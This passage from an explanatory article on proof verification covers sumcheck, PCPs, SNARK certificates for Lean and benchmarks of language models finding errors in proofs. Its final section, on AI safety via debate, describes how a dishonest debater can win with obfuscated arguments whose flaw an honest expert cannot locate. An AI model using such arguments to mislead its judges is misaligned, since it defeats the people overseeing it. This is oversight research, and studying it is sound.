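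If t is large enough, the gain in the second operation outweighs both losses. The rounds continue until the fraction reaches some constant that doesn't depend on the proof's length. Taking 1/8 as that constant for illustration, and assuming that each round exactly doubles the fraction, the numbers develop like this:

| Rounds | Violated fraction | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a violation |
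|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 996,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32,768 | about 98,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,100 |
| 15 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 17 | 1 in 8 | 23 |

If the prover supplies a valid proof, no rule fails at any stage, so the doubling never produces a false alarm.

Each round multiplies the size of the network by a constant. If that constant were 10, seventeen rounds would make the network 10¹⁷ times larger. Dinur therefore also describes a shortcut that starts from an earlier encoding in which the violated fraction is already fairly large, so the number of further rounds grows only with log log n. The final length is n times a power of log n, and the verifier still reads a constant number of bits.

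### The sumcheck protocol

In an interactive proof, the verifier sends random challenges and the prover answers them, so the prover doesn't have to write out a huge encoded proof. Sumcheck, an interactive proof from around 1990, lets a verifier check a sum with a huge number of terms without adding them up.

Take the function

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂

over the integers modulo 97. At (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) its values are 0, 2, 1 and 4, so their sum is 7. An honest prover claims 7 and a dishonest one claims 8. The verifier doesn't add the four values. It asks for a polynomial in one variable, X, that gives the sum over x₂ with X in place of x₁. The honest answer is g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 3X + 2. The rest of the exchange runs as follows, with 10 and 5 as the verifier's random numbers:

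| Step | Prover who claims 7 | Prover who claims 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends first polynomial | 3X + 2 | 4X + 2 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 5 = 7, as claimed | 2 + 6 = 8, as claimed |
| Verifier sends r₁ = 10 and computes the polynomial there | 32 | 42 |
| Prover sends second polynomial, for g(10, X) | 12X + 10 | 22X + 10 |
| Verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 22 = 32, as required | 10 + 32 = 42, as required |
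| Verifier picks r₂ = 5 and computes the polynomial there | 70 | 120, which is 23 modulo 97 |
| Verifier computes g(10, 5) itself | 70, so it accepts | 70, so it rejects |

The dishonest prover can't send the true first polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. It has to send a different line, and two different lines meet in at most one point. Here 4X + 2 and 3X + 2 meet only at X = 0, so the verifier has at most a 1/97 chance of picking the point where they agree. At X = 10 they differ, which leaves the prover with another false claim, that g(10,0) + g(10,1) is 42. The second round gives the prover at most another 1/97 chance of escaping detection, so the total chance of successful cheating is at most 2/97, or about 2.1%. Three independent runs reduce it to less than one in 100,000.

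The order of the messages is essential. A prover who knew that r₁ would be 10 could send 54X + 74. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8 modulo 97, and its value at X = 10 is the true one, 32. The prover could then answer honestly from that point on, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

The verifier saves work when g has many variables. If g has 20 variables, each 0 or 1, there are 2²⁰ values to add. If g is also linear in each variable, the prover sends only 20 linear polynomials. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 20/p, which is less than one in 10¹⁶ for p = 2⁶¹ − 1. The prover still has to do all the additions, and the verifier must be able to compute g at one random point.

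People have also checked the protocol itself by machine. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes a formalisation in Isabelle, and *ArkLib* is a Lean library of proofs about sumcheck and related protocols.

### Checking a computation layer by layer

When the sum describes a long computation, computing g at one random point is difficult because g depends on intermediate results that the verifier hasn't calculated. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, solves this by making the prover justify those results too.

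They write the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications in layers. The input enters at the bottom, every later layer combines pairs of numbers from the layer below, and the output is at the top. Adding 2²⁰ numbers in pairs, for instance, takes 20 layers. The verifier works downwards:

1. The prover's claim about the output becomes a claim about one entry in the encoded top layer.
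2. That entry is a weighted sum that depends on the numbers in the layer below, so the two parties run sumcheck on it. At the end the verifier needs two entries of the encoded layer below.
3. A further exchange reduces the two entries to one, and the procedure moves down a layer.
4. At the bottom, the claim is about one entry of the encoded input. The verifier has the input and computes the entry itself.

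If the original claim was false, the claims about lower layers will almost certainly be false too, and the verifier will catch the last one by comparing it with the input. Unlike bisection with hashes, the protocol needs no assumption about the prover's computing power.

For an input of length n and a circuit with S operations in d layers, the verifier's work is n times a polynomial in d and log S. The method therefore saves the verifier a lot of work on shallow computations, but little on a program in which each operation depends on the previous one. The verifier also needs a short description of the circuit, because reading the full wiring would take as long as running the circuit.

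Proof checking should suit this method fairly well because all the steps of a formal proof are already written down, so a circuit can check many of them in parallel. A long calculation inside one step, such as the one behind a one-word `rfl` proof, is less suitable. The verifier also still has to read the whole proof, so the method only reduces how much it calculates.

### What a rejection leaves open

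In the sumcheck example, the prover who claimed 8 sent exactly the messages an honest prover would send if its only mistake were taking g(1,1) to be 5 instead of 4. But the verifier learns only that 23 is not 70. Both numbers depend on all four values of g, so the mismatch doesn't identify g(1,1) as the error. A prover who knew all four values and lied about the sum could have sent the same messages.

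The main limit of encoded and interactive proofs as a way to find errors is that a rejection shows that something is wrong, but generally not which step of the original proof is wrong. In the layered protocol, a dishonest prover can carry a false claim through every layer, so the check may fail at the input even if the only false number is at the output. A failed rule in a PCP likewise involves entries of the encoding, each of which may depend on large parts of the proof.

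To locate the error, somebody has to run a checker on the unencoded proof or settle a dispute by bisection. An honest prover would normally find the error before encoding anything, because it has to run the checker anyway. Random checks therefore mainly help a reader who doesn't trust the prover and only wants to know whether to accept the result.

They also apply only to formal proofs, because the rules for combining steps have to be exact before anyone can turn them into polynomials.

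### Short certificates for Lean proofs

A PCP works only if the prover can't change it after learning where the verifier will look, which is hard to guarantee over a network. As Goldwasser and colleagues explain, Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a hash tree. The prover commits to the whole encoded proof by sending the tree's root, then reveals only the entries the verifier asks for. Silvio Micali replaced the verifier's questions with values computed by a hash function, so the prover can produce a complete certificate without interacting with the verifier. Both solutions are secure only against provers with limited computing power.

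Modern certificates of this kind are called SNARKs. Many are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. A company could use a zero-knowledge SNARK to show that its software meets a specification without publishing the proof, which might give away details of the code.

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University applied the idea to Lean in a system called zkPi. According to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, they presented it at a security conference in 2024, and the US National Security Agency later gave the paper an award. They hand-designed the circuits that check a proof and left out some of Lean's features.

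Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, avoid handmade circuits. Their macroLean runs nanoda, the independent Lean checker written in Rust, inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is a simulated computer that also produces a certificate that it ran a given program correctly. It can issue a long certificate of several megabytes, or compress that into a zero-knowledge one of about 4 kilobytes. They tested it on three tiny theorems:

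| Theorem | Checking directly in Lean | Making the long certificate | Checking it | Making the 4 KB certificate | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬¬¬A → ¬A | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 58 ms | 15 min | 292 ms |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 105 s | 151 ms | 19 min | 274 ms |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120 s | 135 ms | 16 min | 276 ms |

The certificates aren't useful for theorems this small, because even checking them takes longer than checking the proof in Lean. But the short certificate takes about 0.3 seconds to check in every case, so it should save time for any proof that takes the kernel longer than that to check.

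The obstacle is the prover's work. Making the long certificate took between 10,000 and 46,000 times as long as the direct check, which fits Arun and colleagues' estimate for cryptographic proofs. At the same ratios, a certificate for Mathlib, which the official kernel checks in about half an hour, would take between eight months and three years to make on a similar machine. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from three tiny theorems, and a prover could shorten the time by dividing the work among many machines.

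Their other system, microLean, uses a simplified logic and a programming language made for such certificates. It was faster than macroLean on all three theorems when macroLean included zero-knowledge, but it failed to produce a certificate that √2 is irrational.

The developers of *Ix*, a platform that turns Lean programs into certificates, claim much better figures for the reader. They say a certificate is about 1 kilobyte and takes under 100 milliseconds to check, whatever the program's size, and that one certificate could cover all of Mathlib. Checking it would be about 20,000 times faster than running the official kernel, but reducing the computation needed to produce a certificate is the harder problem.

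A bug in the checker can also make a certificate valid when the proof it certifies is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a case outside mathematics in which Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a type of encryption. Trail of Bits found bugs in the code behind the proof and used them to make a valid certificate for an even better algorithm, even though it had no such algorithm.

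The same could happen with Lean. Wang and colleagues' report is from May 2026, two months before the fix to the bug that made nanoda accept the Collatz disproof. Someone could probably have used that version of nanoda to produce a certificate for the disproof. If the certificate were zero-knowledge, nobody else could have seen the proof, and Gopinathan found the bug in Lean's kernel by cutting that proof down.

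### Models that prove their own answers

A language model can also play the prover. Amit and colleagues (2025) call a model self-proving if it is trained to convince a verifier that each of its answers is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the verifier must reject wrong answers from every possible prover, while the model's success in proving right answers is guaranteed only on average over the kinds of questions it receives.

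A model asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 might answer 6 and add the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so none can be greater than 6. If the model answered 3 instead, it could not supply a valid equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

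A model that gives a valid proof for 95% of questions would therefore leave the user without a verified answer to the other 5%, but the verifier would never accept a wrong answer. A model that only answers 95% of questions correctly, without proofs, is much less useful because the user can't tell which answers are wrong.

The hard part is supplying the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on a hand-designed one, so they suit tasks for which someone can write an exact check. Lean's kernel is already such a verifier for formal mathematics, and an AI system that submits a Lean proof with its answer works in much the same way. Nobody has written a verifier with a comparable guarantee for proofs in ordinary prose.

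## How well do language models find the first wrong step in an informal proof?

No program can use exact rules to check every step of a proof written in ordinary prose, so researchers ask language models to read it. In the usual test, a model receives a problem and a solution in numbered steps, and must return either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. For the false derivation of 2 = 1, the model should return 5.

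A model can detect an error without locating it. Suppose it gives these answers on six solutions:

| Solution | Right answer | Model's answer | Right verdict? | Right step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| B | Correct | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| C | Step 2 | Step 4 | Yes | No |
| D | Step 5 | Step 6 | Yes | No |
| E | Step 3 | Step 3 | Yes | Yes |
| F | Step 1 | Step 5 | Yes | No |

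The model separates the sound solutions from the faulty ones with a validity score of 100%. Its exact accuracy is 50% overall and 25% on the four faulty solutions.

Several benchmarks combine a, the share of correct solutions that the model accepts, with b, the share of faulty solutions where it correctly identifies the first wrong step. Their score, called F1, is 2ab/(a + b). Here a is 100% and b is 25%, so F1 is 40%. A model that accepts every solution has an a of 100% and a b of 0%, so its F1 is 0%, although the ordinary average of a and b is 50%.

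### The early benchmarks

BIG-Bench Mistake was the first benchmark to pose this task explicitly, according to *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its 2,186 examples include multi-step arithmetic and tracking objects that people swap. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human judgements on single steps of model-written solutions. Developers use such data to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. To locate an error, developers take the first step that scores below a chosen threshold.

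*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test of 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models for problems from grade school to olympiad level. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see a reference solution, yet they often disagreed. Each solution went to three annotators, then to a fourth and fifth if necessary, until three gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. This left the clearer cases, so ProcessBench probably makes the task look easier than it is.

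A solution with the right final answer can still contain a wrong step, especially if the problem is hard. Annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions in the grade-school set and 51.8% of those in Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

The models tested were from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini did better than GPT-4o and the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which did about equally well. Most process reward models did worse than general language models on the harder problems.

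### Locating an error by finishing the solution

Human labels are expensive, so in 2024 Luo and colleagues proposed OmegaPRM, which labels steps automatically. Suppose an eight-step solution ends in a wrong answer, and the developers know the right one. The search works like this:

1. Give a language model steps 1 to 4 and have it finish the solution several times.
2. If any attempt reaches the right answer, treat steps 1 to 4 as sound and search steps 5 to 8. If none does, search steps 1 to 4.
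3. Keep halving until one step is left.

OmegaPRM's procedure resembles the bisection of a disputed computation, except that the referee in such a dispute compares exact states. Each decision in OmegaPRM depends on whether a model happens to succeed, which can mislead the search in two ways.

A model can recover from a wrong step. Suppose a solution computes 17 × 24 in three steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, and 340 + 78 = 418. The second step is wrong, since 17 × 4 is 68. But a model that continues from the first two steps may correct the error and reach the right answer, 408. The search then treats both steps as sound and marks the addition as the first error, even though the addition is correct.

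A model can also fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard. If it has a 10% chance of finishing correctly from a sound beginning, eight attempts will all fail about 43% of the time. When they do, the search goes on to look for an error in steps that have none. It then gives the wrong answer, because it never returns to the half it has discarded.

The method also requires a final answer to compare with. A proof's conclusion is given in advance, so reaching it doesn't show whether the steps are correct.

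Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, make a related criticism of process reward models in general, arguing that they measure whether a step could lead to the right answer rather than whether it is right. The objection applies best to models trained on labels like OmegaPRM's, and less to those trained on PRM800K, where people judged the steps directly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives some support for human labels. On ProcessBench, a reward model trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1, and the best reward model had been trained on a large additional set of step labels.

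### Hard2Verify and the models of 2025

Hard2Verify tests verifiers on longer and harder arguments. Pandit and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but its results are for models from 2025 and earlier. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier can't succeed just by knowing the final answer.

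Annotators, most of whom had an advanced degree, judged all 1,860 steps, and three rounds of review followed. The work took over 500 hours. A step counts as wrong if it makes a mistake, lacks sufficient justification, or relies on an earlier mistake. By this rule, lines 6 and 7 of the false derivation of 2 = 1 would also be wrong.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, and this table gives the F1 scores of six. The middle column shows scores when the model had to name the first wrong step directly. The last column shows scores when it judged every step and the first one it marked wrong counted as its answer.

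| Verifier | Is the whole solution correct? | First error, asked directly | First error, after judging every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 63.9 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

All six were much better at judging the whole solution than at finding the first error. The weak verifiers failed mainly because they marked almost every step as correct. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, so success on easier solutions did not reliably predict success here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, also fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here.

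In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an equation to hold for all inputs but proved it for only one. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance and one of the weaker verifiers, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

More reasoning before the verdict helped considerably. For gpt-oss-120B, the F1 score on individual steps rose from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at the highest. But when Pandit and colleagues ran the smaller gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, taking a majority vote over up to 16 answers barely changed the result.

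### AdvancedMathBench and the models of 2026

Newer models still make many mistakes on university mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) collects 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts with doctoral-level training decided whether each proof was valid and marked the faulty steps. The benchmark tests models from the months up to July 2026.

An AI grader compared each model's explanation with the experts' analysis, including the location of the error. Its grades agreed with human experts' grades in 96.7% of cases. The last column below counts a rejection only if the grader also accepted the explanation.

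| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best models gave a sound reason for rejecting only slightly more than half of the invalid proofs. When GPT-5.5 rejected an invalid proof, its explanation was unsatisfactory about a quarter of the time, so an author who relied on that explanation would have looked for the wrong problem.

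These percentages understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model gave conflicting verdicts when it checked them repeatedly, and dropped the ones that were easy to judge.

A model that rarely makes a certain mistake in its own proofs may still overlook it in someone else's. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs, only 2 of its 94 failures were structural errors, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. As a verifier, it accepted 112 invalid proofs, 25 of them because it missed a structural error.

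Training on expert judgements helps. Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on about 2,000 of them and about 1,200 repaired proofs. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs outside the training data, it reached an F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. This test measured only the verdict on the whole proof, so the improvement may not extend to locating errors.

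### Reading sentence by sentence, and filling in the details

A verifier that reads a whole proof at once may let a confident tone carry it past a weak step. One remedy is to check every sentence separately. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, goes further and has the model rewrite each step in more detail. The idea is that a step with a gap will resist elaboration. The procedure is roughly this:

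1. Split the proof into small steps and mark each one as open.
2. Write out an open step in full, keeping its original argument. List what it takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from the literature and which routine rules it uses.
3. Mark the step as verified if everything it relies on has a proof or a precise source.
4. Mark it as flawed only if the model can point to a definite mistake, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. Then examine the objection again, and reopen the step if it was only a quibble.
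5. Accept the proof if every step is verified. Reject it after a confirmed flaw, or after five rounds without progress.

Sun tested elaboration on 21 proofs by AI systems, 11 valid and 10 invalid, of problems from First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics. All the methods compared here used the same model, Codex 5.4. Elaboration and plain sentence-by-sentence checking each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, compared with an average of 15.3 when the model read the whole proof at once. Elaboration caught all 10 invalid proofs but rejected 3 valid ones, while sentence-by-sentence checking caught 9 and rejected 2. The test supports checking in small pieces, but it doesn't establish that the extra writing elaboration requires is worthwhile.

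Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when given a simple prompt to find flaws or serious gaps, which weakens the case for either method. Sun suspects that its developers had trained it on public discussions of these problems. That is plausible, but it is equally possible that a good model with a suitable prompt needs no elaborate procedure for proofs of this kind.

### Pseudo-formalisation

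Formal proofs are easy to check partly because each theorem states its assumptions and can be checked separately. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give informal proofs the same structure while keeping them in ordinary language. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with premises, a conclusion, a short proof and a list of the other modules it uses. The resulting dependency graph must not contain a cycle.

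The system then checks the modules one at a time. It gives the model each module's premises and proof, along with the statements of the modules it uses, and treats those statements as correct. Another call to the model reviews all the objections, discards those too minor for the user's chosen strictness, and traces the rest to places in the original text. The system can repeat the whole process and collect the objections from every run.

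One example comes from a solution to an olympiad problem about a set S of numbers. An early result shows that S can't contain both d and −d. A later step treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it contains a positive and a negative number but no number together with its negative. This error is easy to miss in a long solution. The rewritten version puts the earlier result right next to the proof that misuses it, and the model noticed the error.

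Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if every module is short and uses few others, the amount of text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof, though the number of checks does. This is useful because language models tend to get worse as their input gets longer.

With objections pooled from eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, pseudo-formalisation raised 28% fewer false objections per solution than direct judging, and both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps. Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The team tested both methods on 100 papers whose authors had later reported a specific error. Pseudo-formalisation found more of these errors than direct judging, but both still missed roughly 40% after eight runs. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no reported error, although some of these may be real, unreported mistakes.

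While rewriting the text, a model may silently repair a flaw or introduce a new one. The system therefore has an optional step in which a model compares the new version with the original and corrects the differences.

### Translating single steps into Lean

A language model's judgement can always be wrong, so some systems translate individual steps into a formal language and let a proof assistant check them. StepProof and Safe took this approach in 2025. FaithSieve, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, applies it specifically to finding the first error:

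1. A language model splits the proof into smaller steps and records what is known and what remains to be proved before and after each one. The result is a tree that shows how the argument branches.
2. The model scores every small step for suspicion and selects the earliest suspicious one, along with a few steps before it. On average this leaves about 5 of 16.
3. It turns each selected step into an explicit claim and translates the claim into Lean. Simple numerical claims go to a calculator program instead.
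4. Another check compares the Lean statement with the original claim, to guard against misformalisation.
5. The system tries for up to ten minutes to prove the statement or, if the step looks wrong, its negation. Failure to find a proof counts as inconclusive.
6. It combines this evidence with the model's own reading and reports the earliest step that has reliable evidence against it.

In one example, a solution derives 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concludes that a = 4/3. FaithSieve translated the claim, and Lean proved the conclusion false. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5, but the explanation in the FaithSieve paper incorrectly gives 30a = 24 and a = 4/5. Lean's refutation of 4/3 doesn't depend on that explanation.

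The comparison in stage 4 is the weak point. Two experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements and found that 20 did not express the original claim. The system had accepted 13 of these. Some were trivial, and others had extra assumptions or a weaker conclusion. The check is still necessary. With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve found the right answer for 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs. Relaxing the check lowered this to 70.9%, so using badly checked formal evidence was slightly less accurate than using none and having GPT-5.4 read the proofs directly, which achieved 72.3%.

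Wang and colleagues also tested the tree of proof states without Lean or any separate review of the small steps. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 72.3% to 75.7%, and that of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 53.7% to 65.7%. Laying out the structure of the argument clearly seems to help weaker models most.

### Gains, false alarms and cost

The table compares each method with the same model's direct reading of the whole proof.

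| Method | Test | Result, with direct reading in brackets | False alarms, with direct reading in brackets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-by-sentence checking | 21 research proofs, Codex 5.4 | 18 verdicts right (15.3) | 2 of 11 valid proofs (3.7) | One check per sentence |
| Elaboration of each step | Same | 18 verdicts right (15.3) | 3 of 11 valid proofs (3.7) | Several rounds of writing, with literature searches |
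| Pseudo-formalisation | 16 research proofs with 24 known errors, GPT-5.5 | 66% of errors found (54%) | 23% of objections (24%) | One rewriting, plus a check per module |
| Tree of proof states | 350 olympiad-style proofs, GPT-5.4 | 75.7% exact (72.3%) | – | Building the tree, plus one judgement |
| Tree and Lean (FaithSieve) | Same | 81.4% exact (72.3%) | 9.2% of valid proofs (21.6%) | About 137 times as much text |

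In a test on 50 problems, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while direct reading used about 900.

FaithSieve's advantage over direct reading came from rejecting fewer valid proofs and locating errors more accurately. Its use of Lean did not help it catch more invalid proofs on either of the two sets tested. On the olympiad-style set, both methods accepted 8 of the 197 invalid proofs. FaithSieve got 32 more answers exactly right, 19 from rejecting fewer valid proofs and 13 from naming the right step more often. On the second set, of 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve accepted 6 of the 70 invalid ones and direct reading accepted 4.

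The baseline was also weak, because in the university test Wang and colleagues limited the direct reader to 64 tokens of output, which left it almost no room to reason. Hard2Verify suggests that longer reasoning alone can bring a large improvement. To test whether the extra computing explained their results, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a comparable amount without Lean on 200 problems from BIG-Bench Mistake. A vote among 241 answers got 51% right, no better than a single answer, because the model often repeated the same mistake. A more careful procedure, in which the model challenged and defended possible errors, got 55.5% with slightly less computing than FaithSieve, which got 61%. Lean therefore probably contributes something, but Wang and colleagues had switched off this model's reasoning mode too, so the benefit for a model that reasons at length is still uncertain.

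GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote all the proofs in FaithSieve's two sets. Pandit and colleagues found that errors by weaker models are easier to catch, so 81% is probably too high for proofs by current models.

### What counts as the first error?

Two careful readers can agree about everything in a proof and still name different steps as the first wrong one if they define that step differently. Suppose step 2 contains an easily corrected slip in notation, and step 9 assumes what the proof is meant to show. An annotator for ProcessBench might well choose step 2, since the rule asks for the earliest error. Wang and colleagues' annotators would choose step 9, because they look for the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable and that a reader can't easily repair.

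Kong and colleagues avoid a single label for this reason. Their experts read the whole proof and record the first fatal error, which invalidates the argument, separately from recoverable errors, which need only a small correction. In the example, the error in step 2 is recoverable and the one in step 9 is fatal. Separate labels are more useful to an author, who needs to know whether the proof still supports the theorem. But they take more work to produce, and the annotators have to decide what counts as a small correction.

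Another disagreement concerns errors that only later steps expose. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a verifier reading forwards may accept a wrong step because it looks plausible, then reject a later step where the consequences become obvious. Their system, PRO, therefore checks both whether each step follows from what comes before and whether it supports the next step. If the two checks conflict, PRO breaks the passage into smaller pieces and checks it again. It then compares several earlier steps as possible sources of the problem, partly by rewriting them and testing the effect.

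This approach is useful because verifiers can miss the first error and object only to a later step. For example, a model may miss a subtle miscalculation in step 3 but notice in step 7 that a probability exceeds 1. Working backwards from step 7 is then a sensible way to find the miscalculation.

How much detail a proof needs is harder to settle. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated customary omissions and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Sun's system made a similar mistake when it objected to a proof that divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix, because the problem's stated conditions allow some of those entries to be zero. Specialists, who take for granted that matrices of this kind have positive diagonals, had accepted the proof.

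Such objections, which Sun calls "pedantic hyper-rigor", can be useful, because someone who wants to formalise the proof in Lean will have to supply the missing condition anyway. Barkallah and colleagues make strictness adjustable, since a journal referee and a student may want different answers about the same text.

A strict verifier raises more false alarms as proofs get longer. Solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps. A verifier that wrongly rejects 9% of valid nine-step proofs would raise about ten false alarms on a valid 1,000-step proof, if the false alarms occur independently.

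## What if even an honest expert cannot find the flaw?

A model that reads a proof alone has to notice every error itself. In debate, a second AI system looks for errors and wins if it convinces a judge of one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. The two systems take turns making short statements, one defending an answer and the other attacking it, until a human judge picks a winner.

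The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, because the critic chooses where to look. For the false derivation of 2 = 1, the critic would point to line 5, and the judge would only have to decide whether a − b can be zero. If the author defended line 5, the critic would attack the defence. A debate therefore follows a single path through the argument, however large the rest of it is.

One example from Irving and colleagues is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

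| Disputed range | Alice's count, by half | True count, by half | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. This works like the bisection of a disputed computation, and it requires Bob to know the true count for each half. For a range of numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody could compute those counts. Irving and colleagues' main theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge with polynomial time can then settle any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

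Real debaters have limits, so debate also depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where it holds. In their small experiment, two systems took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But this was an easy case because neither system could lie about a pixel.

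### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The questions came from physics and concerned things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. They called these obfuscated arguments. A debate with one goes roughly like this:

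1. The dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a few claims that together imply it. At least one of them must be false.
2. The honest expert knows that the conclusion is false, for reasons of their own, but can't tell which claim is the false one.
3. The expert has to contest one claim, so they guess. The dishonest debater supports that claim with several smaller ones, and the expert has to guess again.
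4. The debate ends at a claim small enough for the judge to check. After so many guesses this claim is probably true, so the dishonest debater wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaner example, based on prime numbers. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, by Fermat's little theorem. So 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose a dishonest debater says that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 5 divides it, and no number from 6 to 9 does either. (Checking up to 9 is enough, because any factor above 9 would be paired with one below 10.) The expert knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which from the remainder.

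Anyone can find that 91 is 7 × 13 by trying small numbers. For the product of two 300-digit primes, a computer can run a similar test in moments to show that the number is not prime, but there is no known practical way to find the factors. The dishonest debater can keep halving the range about a thousand times, and each time the expert has to guess which half contains a factor.

This example has a weakness that the physics arguments lacked. The expert could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality, so failing to name a factor proves little. In the physics debates, the expert might only have a feeling, from having solved many similar problems, that the argument took a suspicious route, and a judge without that experience can't check the feeling.

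### A hundred steps at 99% each

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument is more likely wrong than right, even though no single step looks bad.

An expert who knows that exactly one step is wrong, but has no idea which, would also give every step 99%.

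| What the expert believes | Each step is right | All 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors occur independently | 99% | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong, and it could be any of them | 99% | 0% |
| Either all the steps are right or all are wrong | 99% | 99% |

So a judge can't work out the chance that the whole argument is right from the chances for single steps. A judge who checks one random step of the expert's flawed argument will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, compared with 100% for a sound argument. An honest critic of the flawed argument will say that it contains an error they can't locate, and a dishonest critic of a sound argument can say the same.

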